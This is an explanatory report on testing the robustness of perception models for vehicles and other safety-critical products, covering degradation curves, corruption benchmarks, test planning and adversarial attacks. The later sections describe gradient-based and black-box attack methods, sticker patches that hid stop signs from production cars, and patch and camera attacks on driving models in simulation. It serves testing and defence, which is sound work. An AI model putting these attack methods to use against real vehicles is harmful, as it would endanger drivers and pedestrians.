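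The rules are stricter for bodies that issue certificates. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, bars them from offering consultancy to their clients. The European Union's medical device regulation likewise bars the bodies that assess devices from advising makers on the design of those devices. Without such rules, a certifier could be judging its own advice, and it would have a motive to find faults so that it could sell advice on fixing them.

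A specialist firm that issues no certificates may find faults and help to repair them and write up the evidence. Its "audit report" is therefore a document that a maker submits to an assessor, not an approval. The firm itself may also go unchecked. Karner and colleagues found that British buyers struggle to tell good testing companies from bad ones because there is no certification scheme for testers. They add that accreditation bodies may not yet know enough about the subject to run one.

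Numalis helps to write standards, and it has a commercial interest in making its own method the expected one. A company profile published by World AI Cannes, a trade event, presents Saimple as a tool that helps with the requirements of ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on assessing neural networks' robustness, and gives as a reason that Numalis's chief executive is the standard's editor. That role isn't evidence of how many faults Saimple finds. Numalis is also working on a framework for the bodies that will assess products under the EU's AI Act. Companies commonly send experts to write standards, and an ISO standard needs approval from national bodies, so one editor can't simply write a product into it.

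### What a vendor's claims are worth

Vendors mostly publish descriptions of what their tools do, and few measurements of how well they work. Keysight says most rival tools analyse only a dataset or a model, while its own also examines behaviour in use, but its *AI Software Integrity Builder* page gives no measured comparison to support this. The research with York is meant to produce ways to score safety and generate evidence, and Keysight expects the results to shape later versions of the tool. Some of the methods for turning the tool's output into a safety argument were evidently still unfinished eight months after the launch.

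A company's reported figures also need careful reading. Safe Intelligence reported in 2025 that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, according to a profile on the event site that hosts AI Engineer's *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*. That is about nine times the size of the detector that Zhang and colleagues started from. But a classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector has to find an unknown number of objects and draw a box around each. Parameter count also doesn't show how much rain or rotation a model withstood, and according to the profile, the mathematical guarantee holds only under specified conditions.

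The start-up IVEX analyses recordings from vehicle tests. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the company says its software can cut the time engineers spend on analysis by more than 95 per cent, and that it once processed 400 hours of driving data with eight hours of engineers' time. A buyer would also want to know how many errors the software missed that a person would have caught.

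Published case studies with useful numbers are scarce, probably because a client gains little from publishing its product's failures. Octopize, which sells synthetic data, had Numalis use Saimple to compare two models that read electrocardiograms, one trained on real recordings and the other on synthetic ones. They found the two about equally robust. Both companies had something to sell, and equal robustness could still mean that both models were fragile. Public bodies are sometimes more open. British police forces had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory published a report in 2023. In the industries discussed here, SMIRK still has an unusually complete public account of its requirements, tests and failures, but it runs only in a simulator.

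A buyer can get better evidence by testing the firm itself. The buyer could train a detector without any pictures of children, hand it over without mentioning this, and see whether the firm finds the weakness. The buyer could also run a free tool on the same model and check what the paid one adds.

### Can a firm live on this?

Public prices are rare too, and public contracts tend to combine robustness tests with other work. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a £17.5 million contract for technical support to the Defence AI Centre. Advai shares it with four other suppliers, including Capgemini and Deloitte, and the work ranges from AI assurance to generative AI and data science. Advai's share is not public, so the price of a test cannot be estimated from the total.

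Karner and colleagues cite an estimate that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024, but this covers far more than robustness testing, including advice on ethics and compliance. They also describe contracts so short that a supplier can't tell whether its project will continue past the pilot stage, and a young company with a few million pounds of investment can't wait long for a second contract.

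Free software can do some of the simpler work. CEA-List publishes CAISAR, an open-source platform for checking trained models, and in 2018 IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defences. An engineer who knows these tools can do a good deal without buying anything. Large organisations can also build their own test teams, as British intelligence agencies did when few outside firms existed. Some of the organisations that Karner and colleagues interviewed preferred in-house testing because vetting a new company takes a long time.

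Larger test companies buy all or part of specialist firms. Four years after it invested in neurocat, dSPACE (2025) took over the business of dissecto, which makes tools for testing vehicle cybersecurity. It planned to combine these tools with its own products. Such a deal gives a small firm money and access to customers, but it also makes the firm part of a group that sells development tools to the same carmakers, so assessors may see it as less independent.

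Several specialists have broadened what they sell. In 2026 Safe Intelligence introduced Spec27, which tests AI applications and agents without access to their code. In *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset*, Numalis now offers help with AI governance and with certifying employees' skills. These companies may simply be growing, or too few makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices may pay for robustness tests to support a company.

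New firms still enter the market. Aptly, a spin-off from the Dutch research institute TNO, has raised €500,000 for software that judges whether a self-driving car makes competent decisions in traffic, according to IO+'s *Testing how well AI drives* (2026). That is less than an eighth of what Safe Intelligence raised. Cars and aircraft stay in service for decades, longer than many start-ups last. A client should therefore make sure that it owns the test data and scripts and can rerun the tests if the testing firm no longer exists.

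## How is a model tested against weather, wear and unfamiliar data?

Most of the test scripts that a specialist firm hands over take images with known answers, degrade them slightly, run the model and record its score, then repeat this with stronger degradation. The tester plots the scores against the strength of the degradation to get a *severity curve*, and draws the required minimum score on the same chart. The point where the curve drops below that minimum shows how much fog, blur or dirt the model can tolerate.

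### Reading a severity curve

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured such curves for detectors that locate road users in three dimensions. One detector, BEVFusion-MIT, combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its average precision across all classes was 66.9 on unaltered data. The researchers then simulated five conditions at five levels each.

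| Simulated condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 63.7 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Glare | 65.2 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| Fog | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 57.9 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 65.5 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 59.4 | 48.8 | 28.1 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the requirement is a score of at least 55. The detector passes at every level of darkness and glare, through level 4 in fog and level 3 in rain, but only at level 1 in snow. Reporting only the average of all 25 scores, 53.4, would hide the good results in darkness and the near-total failure in heavy snow.

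The night scores barely fall because the simulated darkness affects only the cameras, and the lidar still works. The score of DETR3D, a camera-only detector, falls from 34.3 on unaltered data to 2.0 at the darkest level.

A level is just a setting in the program that alters the images. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 and found that the levels did not match. They suggest using standard image-quality metrics to measure how much each altered image differs from the original. This makes levels from different programs easier to compare, but it doesn't convert them into metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour, the units needed to define an operational design domain.

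The score on the vertical axis can also mislead. Average precision combines results over all confidence thresholds, but a car uses one at a time. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a limit of 20 per cent missed objects and looked for thresholds that met it. A single threshold for all weather left 25.1 per cent of objects undetected in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses just below 20 per cent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second set of images, a threshold chosen on clear days left 28 to 36 per cent of objects undetected at night. Meeting the limit there produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any braking system. A tester should therefore plot misses and false alarms separately, at the threshold the car will use.

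### One number for many curves

Researchers who compare many models often reduce all the curves to one number. The best-known way to do this comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels. For a model f and a corruption c, they added up the error rates E at the five levels s and divided the total by that of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

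**CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) ÷ Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)**

The *mean corruption error* is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps corruptions that are hard for every model from dominating the average. Lower scores are better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7.

A second version, the relative mean corruption error, first subtracts each model's error rate on unaltered images, so it measures only the errors that the corruption adds. In an invented example, a new model is wrong on 20 per cent of unaltered images and on 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 per cent at the five levels of fog. AlexNet is wrong on 45 per cent of unaltered images and on 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent in fog. Summed over the five levels, the new model's corruption error is 250 ÷ 350, or 71 per cent, but its relative corruption error is 150 ÷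 125, or 120 per cent. The new model makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog increases its error rate more. In real models, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the error rate on unaltered images fell from 43.5 per cent for AlexNet to 23.9 per cent for ResNet-50, but relative robustness hardly changed and may even have declined.

Mean corruption error works well for ranking research methods, but it is of little use to a carmaker because it gives frosted glass as much weight as fog and has no pass mark.

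Newer driving benchmarks keep the graded levels but use tasks closer to those a car performs. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applies eight conditions, such as the sudden darkness of a tunnel entrance, to 1,996 driving sequences and measures how they change the path a driving model plans and the reasons it gives. *DRIVE-C* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can judge how badly an image is degraded. A car would need this ability to stop relying on its detector in time. The baseline model's estimates followed the true severity fairly well for underexposure and motion blur, but hardly at all for sensor noise and compression.

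Other benchmarks use photographs of real bad weather, which are scarce. Mahin and colleagues found that scores for cars fell by 22 to 34 per cent at night and scores for trucks by 73 to 91 per cent. The night images contained only 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars, so the truck figure could change a lot with another set of photographs.

The same researchers checked whether confidence scores were still accurate in bad weather. For example, about 80 per cent of detections with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. YOLO11m's scores remained accurate, and were slightly more accurate at night than on clear days. However, this check covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a detector can have accurate scores and still miss many pedestrians.

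### Worn sensors and unfamiliar places

Sensors also age and break. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit with 94 routines that imitate faults in cameras, lidar and radar at four levels of severity. The faults include damaged lenses, dead pixels, lasers that lose power, sensors knocked out of alignment by vibration, and software that silently stops sending data. Some are combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses. The toolkit can apply a fault to consecutive frames and label each frame, so a tester can check whether the car detects the fault. The team demonstrates the faults on recorded drives but has not measured how much each one degrades a detector's performance.

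A dead sensor is simple to imitate by removing its data, and the effect can be surprisingly large. BEVFusion-MIT, which combines camera and lidar data, fell from a score of 66.9 to 56.2 when Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed all camera images. It fell to zero when they removed the lidar data instead, although a detector trained on camera images alone scored 32.6. The model had learned to depend on lidar and could not use the images without it. Six other standard designs that combine the two sensors also scored 0.1 or less without lidar. Designs meant to cope with a missing sensor did much better, and the best scored 41.0.

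No such routine can imitate an unfamiliar place, so the tester needs real images and has to keep whole cities or seasons out of the training data, or whole hospitals and scanners for a medical device. If images from one drive end up in both the training and test data, the model is tested on streets it was trained on.

Tests often change the place and the weather at the same time, as Mahin and colleagues' comparison did. Clear-weather images from the new place can separate the two effects. If a detector scores 80 on familiar streets in clear weather, 70 on new streets in clear weather and 50 on the same new streets in rain, the new place accounts for 10 points of the drop and the rain for 20.

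### Testing without the right answer

Severity curves require labels, and nobody can draw boxes around every pedestrian in millions of recorded images. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only how it should change when the input changes. Light rain should not remove a pedestrian. If a detector finds someone in a dry image and loses that person when the tester adds light rain, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. In symbols, for a change T to the input and the matching change U to the output:

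**f(T(x)) = U(f(x))**

If T adds light rain to the image, U leaves the output unchanged. If T mirrors the image, U mirrors the boxes. Testers usually allow some tolerance, for example by treating two boxes as the same if they overlap enough.

The French research institute CEA-List built a tool called AIMOS for such tests. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two uses. For Renault, the tool made photographs of rear-axle welds progressively blurrier and ranked inspection models by how stable their results were. For Airbus, it tested 45 neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. If another aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right at the same angle, the system's advice should be the mirror image. *CAISAR* (2022) explains that AIMOS generates the mirrored answer automatically and compares it with the network's. The test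 can therefore reveal a problem without anyone working out the best manoeuvre in each case. Of the 45 networks, 42 were consistent more than 95 per cent of the time, and the other three only 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

A network can be consistently wrong. One that always steers towards the other aircraft could pass the mirror test. The relation itself may also be false. Mirroring a street reverses the writing on its signs. Heavy rain can hide a pedestrian, so the tester has to justify how much rain counts as light. A well-chosen relation can still reveal unexpected faults. Brighter street lighting should not make a car brake less for a pedestrian, but it had that effect on the Honda that IIHS tested when the dummy wore white.

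### How many combinations are enough?

Conditions also occur together. Suppose an operational design domain lists ten conditions, such as rain, darkness, glare and lens dirt, and the tester divides each into five levels. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all would take 113 days at one test per second and would be impossible on a test track.

Varying one condition at a time takes the fewest tests. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) did this in a driving simulator, with separate experiments for the pedestrian's size, the weather and other conditions. Detection failed systematically for children and got worse in fog. Because each experiment changed only one condition, the cause was fairly clear. But this method doesn't test combinations of conditions, such as a child in a dark coat at dusk.

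*Pairwise coverage* requires that every level of each condition appear at least once with every level of each other condition. Two conditions with five levels have 25 pairs of levels, and a single test can cover only one of them, so the plan needs at least 25 tests. One test also covers a pair for every other two conditions at the same time, which is why the total stays small. (Exactly 25 tests are enough for up to six conditions. Ten need somewhat more.)

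A pairwise plan needs fewer tests but leaves out most combinations of three or more conditions. Ten conditions with five levels each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations of levels, for a total of 15,000. Each test covers 120 of these, so 40 tests cover at most 4,800, less than a third. If a detector fails only when the coat is dark, the road is wet and another car's headlights are on, a pairwise plan will probably miss the failure. Covering every combination of three takes at least 125 tests, which is still feasible in a simulator.

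Pairwise plans have other gaps:

- A pair may appear in only one test. If the detector fails in one out of ten such scenes, that test will probably pass.
- A failure may lie between two levels, or depend on something that isn't on the list.
- Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy snow on a hot day, and the plan has to replace them without losing the other pairs they covered.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, found little overlap among 23 kinds of degradation. Only one of the 253 pairs, lens flare and haze, ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.94), so dropping conditions that affect models in the same way would barely shorten the list.

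Testers therefore usually add combinations that experts consider dangerous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated a stop sign partly hidden by a tree in several kinds of extreme weather at once. Perception remained unreliable as the car approached the sign, which the researchers took to indicate that the system was far outside its operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues propose working out the domain from recorded operations instead of writing it down in advance. The recordings would show testers which combinations occur, although they may miss rare ones. Programs can also search a simulator for failures.

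### Where the test images come from

A filter alters an existing photograph, so the labels remain valid and the tester can compare the same scene with and without fog. The standard formula for fog is Koschmieder's law. If J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog, the new brightness is

**I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)**

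Here t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.02 per metre, or a visibility of about 150 metres, half the light from a pedestrian 35 metres away gets through. If A is 200, the brightness of a dark coat rises from 30 to about 115. At 70 metres only a quarter of the light gets through and the coat's brightness rises to about 158, so it almost disappears into the fog.

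The filter therefore needs the distance to everything in the scene, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate the distances with a second model. Earlier methods relied on lidar, whose limited range often left distant parts of the scene free of fog. Simpler filters ignore distance and lay the same haze over near and far objects.

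A simulator generates the whole scene, so the tester can move a pedestrian, change the weather and know the exact position of everything. *FogDrive* (2026) uses one to produce camera and lidar data at three densities of fog. However, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences between simulated and real surfaces, backgrounds and sensors among the reasons why detectors trained on simulated images do worse on real images. *FogDrive* recommends checking any result on data from real fog.

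Generative models learn from photographs what rain or night looks like and redraw an image in those conditions. The results can look convincing, but the model may also move, remove or add objects, which makes the original labels wrong.

### Do synthetic results match real ones?

The simplest way to check whether simulated weather looks real is to ask people. In 440 comparisons, Mohamed and Huang's judges preferred the new fog to that of an established method 93 per cent of the time, though it may still not have looked real. *CrowdCC* instead measures the images, and accepts simulated rain or snow only if certain image statistics fall within the range of the middle 80 per cent of real bad-weather photographs. An image that passes can still affect a model differently from real weather.

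Training can reveal differences between synthetic and real images that people don't see. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on their synthetic fog and then, with standard settings, on real fog. These detectors did worse than others trained only on real fog, evidently because they had learned something from the synthetic images that did not apply to real ones. With larger adjustments during the second stage of training, they did better than the detectors trained only on real fog, but by at most 1.2 points.

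The most useful check for a tester is whether models that do well on synthetic images also do well on real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather images. They tested the models on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night, and on clear images altered with Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions at level 3. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

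| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The synthetic snow looked unlike real snow but predicted the results in real snow well. The synthetic fog predicted results in real fog poorly, and the frost filter predicted them better. One likely reason is that the fog filter does not account for distance. Changing a picture's brightness also imitates night poorly, because headlights and street lamps at night leave very bright and very dark areas in the same picture.

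The average correlation is good enough to help a developer choose between models, but a safety case also depends on their actual scores, which a correlation doesn't measure. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a model that passed the synthetic test could still fail on the road. A carmaker therefore needs at least some real images of each important condition to check the scores.

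### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A detector can also pass a test by relying on something that often appears with the object. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the detector may learn to rely on the stripes. It will then do well on test images from the same streets but miss people who cross elsewhere.

The first step is to test the object, such as a pedestrian, separately from the cue, such as the stripes of a crossing. Suppose a detector finds 98 per cent of people on crossings and 85 per cent of people elsewhere. The difference might arise only because people on crossings are closer or easier to see. If the detector also reports a person on 4 per cent of empty crossings, compared with 0.5 per cent of other empty stretches of road, the stripes are a much more likely cause.

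The tester can then edit the images to remove the stripes but leave the person, or the reverse. Editing can leave traces that confuse a detector, so the tester should make a similar edit to an unimportant part of the picture as a control. If the detector misses the person only when the stripes are gone, it was relying on the stripes.

When testers don't know which cue to suspect, a program can look for it. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) change the pixels of an image as little as possible to shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change most show which parts of the image the output depended on. A second model labels these parts as road, sky, building and so on. If a steering model depends on the sky, it has probably learned an irrelevant cue.

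The researchers applied this to three driving functions, using real photographs and versions of the same scenes made by ten image generators. Similarity between the images, or between the model's outputs, was a poor guide to whether the model had relied on the same parts of both pictures. For example, a steering model could choose the same angle for both but follow the lane markings in one and a flaw in the sky in the other. Its success in simulation would then be weak evidence that it would steer well on real roads.

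Safaei and colleagues also tested their method by planting a known cue, which the method detected even though the model's outputs showed no sign of it. They caution that the maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, and they present the method as a way to diagnose problems rather than certify safety. Someone must also decide whether a cue is irrelevant. For example, a detector may reasonably use a zebra crossing as a cue because pedestrians are likely to be there, as long as it still detects people where there is no crossing.

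## How is a model tested against deliberate attack?

An attacker can use a search like the one by Safaei and colleagues to make a driving model fail, and a tester can use one to look for the worst input an attacker could produce. The result depends heavily on what the tester assumes an attacker can do, so the tester first sets out those assumptions in a threat model.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

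An attacker might want to make a car miss a stop sign, detect a sign that isn't there, read one speed limit as another, or simply drive badly. These goals need separate tests because they create different dangers, such as driving through a junction after missing a stop sign or braking in front of a lorry after detecting a false one.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* test, the tester has the model's parameters, while in a *black-box* test the tester sees only the outputs, or not even those. Testers often assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, even if real attackers are unlikely to have it, because parameter files can leak and a model that withstands well-informed attackers should also withstand less informed ones.

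The last part of the threat model is what the attacker can change:

- **The digital input.** The attacker alters the numbers that the model receives, which requires access to the car's electronics or to stored images.
- **A physical object.** A sticker, poster or printed jacket requires no access to the car, but it has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.
- **The sensor.** Sound or electromagnetic interference can distort the image before the model receives it.
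- **Text.** Some newer driving models also take written instructions, which someone could corrupt.
- **The training data.** The attacker acts long before the car is on the road.

A good result against one of these is weak evidence of how a model will perform against the others. A detector that tolerates faint noise over a whole image may still miss a pedestrian standing beside a printed pattern.

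### The standard worst-case search

The standard attack works like training in reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to increase the model's error. The simplest version, which Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe, makes a single adjustment. *Projected gradient descent* makes many small ones and corrects the image after each:

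**xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y))]**

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, f is the model and y is the right answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. For each value in the image, the gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only the sign of each of these rates, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255.

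Suppose ε is 8, α is 2 and one pixel value starts at 100. If the loss keeps rising as the pixel gets brighter, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The attack changes all 6.2 million values in the frame this way at once.

The search can get stuck, so testers repeat it from several random starting points and count the image as a failure if any attempt makes the model answer wrongly. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly on every attempt is its *robust accuracy*. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, testers replace y with that answer and subtract the step instead of adding it.

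A sticker needs a different limit, because it can change a small area completely but leaves the rest of the image alone. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, write this as

**x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p**

where p is the content of the patch and M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The search then changes only p. A printed patch also has to survive changes in distance, angle and light, so the tester averages the loss over many random versions of the scene, a technique called *expectation over transformation*.

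A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust within the stated limits, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. Only a mathematical proof can show that no input within those limits would succeed. A report on a failed attack should therefore at least state how thoroughly the tester searched, including the number of steps, restarts and queries.

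### When the tester sees only the outputs

Without the parameters, the tester can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, did this by adding a random pattern to a patch, subtracting the same pattern, and comparing the model's two responses:

**g ≈ (1 / Nσ) · Σᵢ [J(p + σuᵢ) − J(p − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ**

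Each uᵢ is one of N random patterns, σ is the strength at which it is applied, and J measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants. If adding a pattern increases J, the next version of the patch moves away from that pattern. The researchers estimated about 6,000 queries per patch, based on 20 patterns, two queries per pattern and 150 rounds. They also averaged each result over five slightly altered copies of the image, so the real number may be closer to 30,000. An attacker could easily run that many queries on a copy of the model on a computer, but could not realistically do so if someone had to drive a car past a sign for each one.

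The alternative is a *transfer attack*, in which the tester designs the attack on a similar model, called a *surrogate*, and then tries it on the real target. This works surprisingly often, probably because models that learn the same task from similar images rely on similar features.

### Attacks on production cars

Morgulis and colleagues at the car supplier Harman used their own models to design altered speed-limit signs, and reported that the signs fooled the sign recognition of a production car as it drove past. Later teams also reported successes, but each tested only one car model.

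Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't reveal which one they did not test, to protect the makers. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack.

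The team applied three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers to each of two surrogates. Each function faced six attacks, which made 30 combinations of function and attack. The researchers tested each combination three times on sunny afternoons by driving the car towards the sign at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

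| Car and function | Attacks tried | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |

Two of the 30 attacks worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. In the original papers, the same methods had succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time on average when transferred from one research model to another. Those earlier rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work on a car. The two successful attacks came from methods with transfer rates of 18.9 and 46.1 per cent. The third method had a rate of 89.8 per cent but failed every time, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

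Three runs are very few, since an attack that works 40 per cent of the time would still succeed three times in a row in about 6 per cent of such tests. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every such car sold by all five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. Even so, a published attack that nobody had designed for Car 2 could evidently cause its driver to miss a stop-sign warning. The team informed all four makers before publishing.

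### Why an attack on a model is not yet an attack on a vehicle

The success rate may be low partly because the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. In every run, cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there and cleared it from memory only after passing its position.

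With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed during the whole approach, because one short detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m separate moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack works at each with probability q. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

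**hiding: qᵐ  creating: 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ**

If q is 50 per cent and there are five such moments, a hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time and a creating attack 97 per cent. The average over all images does not show this difference, because it is 50 per cent for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to outdoor measurements of the three hiding methods, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the target model. The average success rates per image were 57, 87 and 48 per cent. When the car's memory was included, the estimated success rates fell to 7, 45 and 5 per cent. The third method did well close to the sign and far from it, but succeeded in only 3 per cent of images at 15 to 20 metres, where a car with a memory would have stored the sign. Successes at successive moments are not really independent, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than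 these estimates.

Memory can't fully explain the results, because Car 1 resisted all six attacks without it, and Car 2 had it but was the only car that failed. Other differences between the makers' models and the surrogates may matter more, but outsiders can't inspect the makers' models.

A missing warning may not lead to a crash. The tests measured only what the car displayed, and a driver who can see the stop sign may stop anyway. A self-driving car might have the junction on its map. To claim that an attack endangers a vehicle, a tester has to trace the error through the vehicle's memory, other sensors, planning software and brakes, and show that none of these corrects it.

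### Newer driving models in simulation

Researchers have since moved beyond the narrow task of sign recognition to test two other kinds of model. *Vision-language models* take in images and text and can describe a scene or recommend an action in words. *End-to-end* models go directly from sensor data to a planned path or to steering and braking. All results in this part come from simulators or recorded images.

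Fernandez and colleagues tested three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. In one, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, with a patch on the advertising panel of a nearby bus shelter. In the other, a car drove along a motorway with a patch on a billboard and a concrete barrier to its right. The researchers counted the attack as successful on an image if the model recommended the dangerous action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian. The models recommended it in 74 to 76 per cent of images under attack, compared with 4 to 6 per cent without an attack.

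A common defence is to act only when the model gives the same recommendation for several images in a row. This would have done little here, because the wrong recommendations lasted for six to eight consecutive images, taken half a second apart. Under attack, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48 per cent of images but recommended the dangerous action in 68 per cent, so it must sometimes have recommended that action even when it mentioned the pedestrian.

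The same group had earlier tried each model's patch on the other two, in Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. These are the success rates in the crossing scene, in per cent:

| Patch designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
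| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Transferred patches succeeded 58 to 72 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in the production cars. The models may be more fragile, but the test was also much easier. The researchers designed and tested the patches in the same simulated town, without printing them or filming them with a real camera, and counted a wrong recommendation as a success even if the next one was right. The comparison runs had no patch, so the study can't show how much of the effect an ordinary, eye-catching advertisement would have had. A random pattern of the same size and brightness would be a useful control.

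Competitions put more attackers to work on the same problem. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe one that drew 54 teams. Each scene had six camera images and a set of questions about driving. Teams could alter the images and add text to the end of the questions. A language model graded the answers, and the score for each question was

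**(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99ⁿ**

where n is the number of characters added. Adding 20 characters cost a team 18 per cent of its score, so most of the leading teams left the questions alone and changed only the images.

In the first phase, the teams knew which model they were attacking. The second phase used new scenes and added a hidden model, Dolphins. The winner of the first phase dropped to fifth place, and another team rose from eighteenth to second. Attacks tuned closely to a known model evidently did not always work on another. The overall winner blurred parts of the images and covered them with faint random characters, and the fifth-placed team wrote short phrases about risks into the pictures. Text unrelated to the real scene apparently influenced the models.

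The scores include wrong answers that the models gave without any attack, so the winning score of 76.6 does not mean that 77 per cent of the attacks worked. One team submitted unaltered images and questions and scored 36.7. The team in twentieth place scored 36.6, about the same as making no attack. The contest tested the models' answers to questions and never had a model drive a car.

### Letting the simulated car drive

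In a *closed-loop* test, the model's output moves the car, and the new position determines what the cameras record next. Small errors can then build up or correct themselves. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. They imitated three attacks on the cameras: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and faint digital changes that make objects appear. The attackers could not query the driving models.

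The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (× 0.6) and runs a red light (× 0.7) scores 42. Blurring every image cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only one image in 11, or about two a second, still cut Transfuser's score to 36.

Some attacked cars did better than the same cars without an attack. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route, but it scored 100 with several settings of the coloured stripes. The published scores appear to come from single runs, so one unlucky moment at a junction could explain many of the differences. The near-total failure under constant blur is convincing, but confirming the smaller effects would take many repeated runs.

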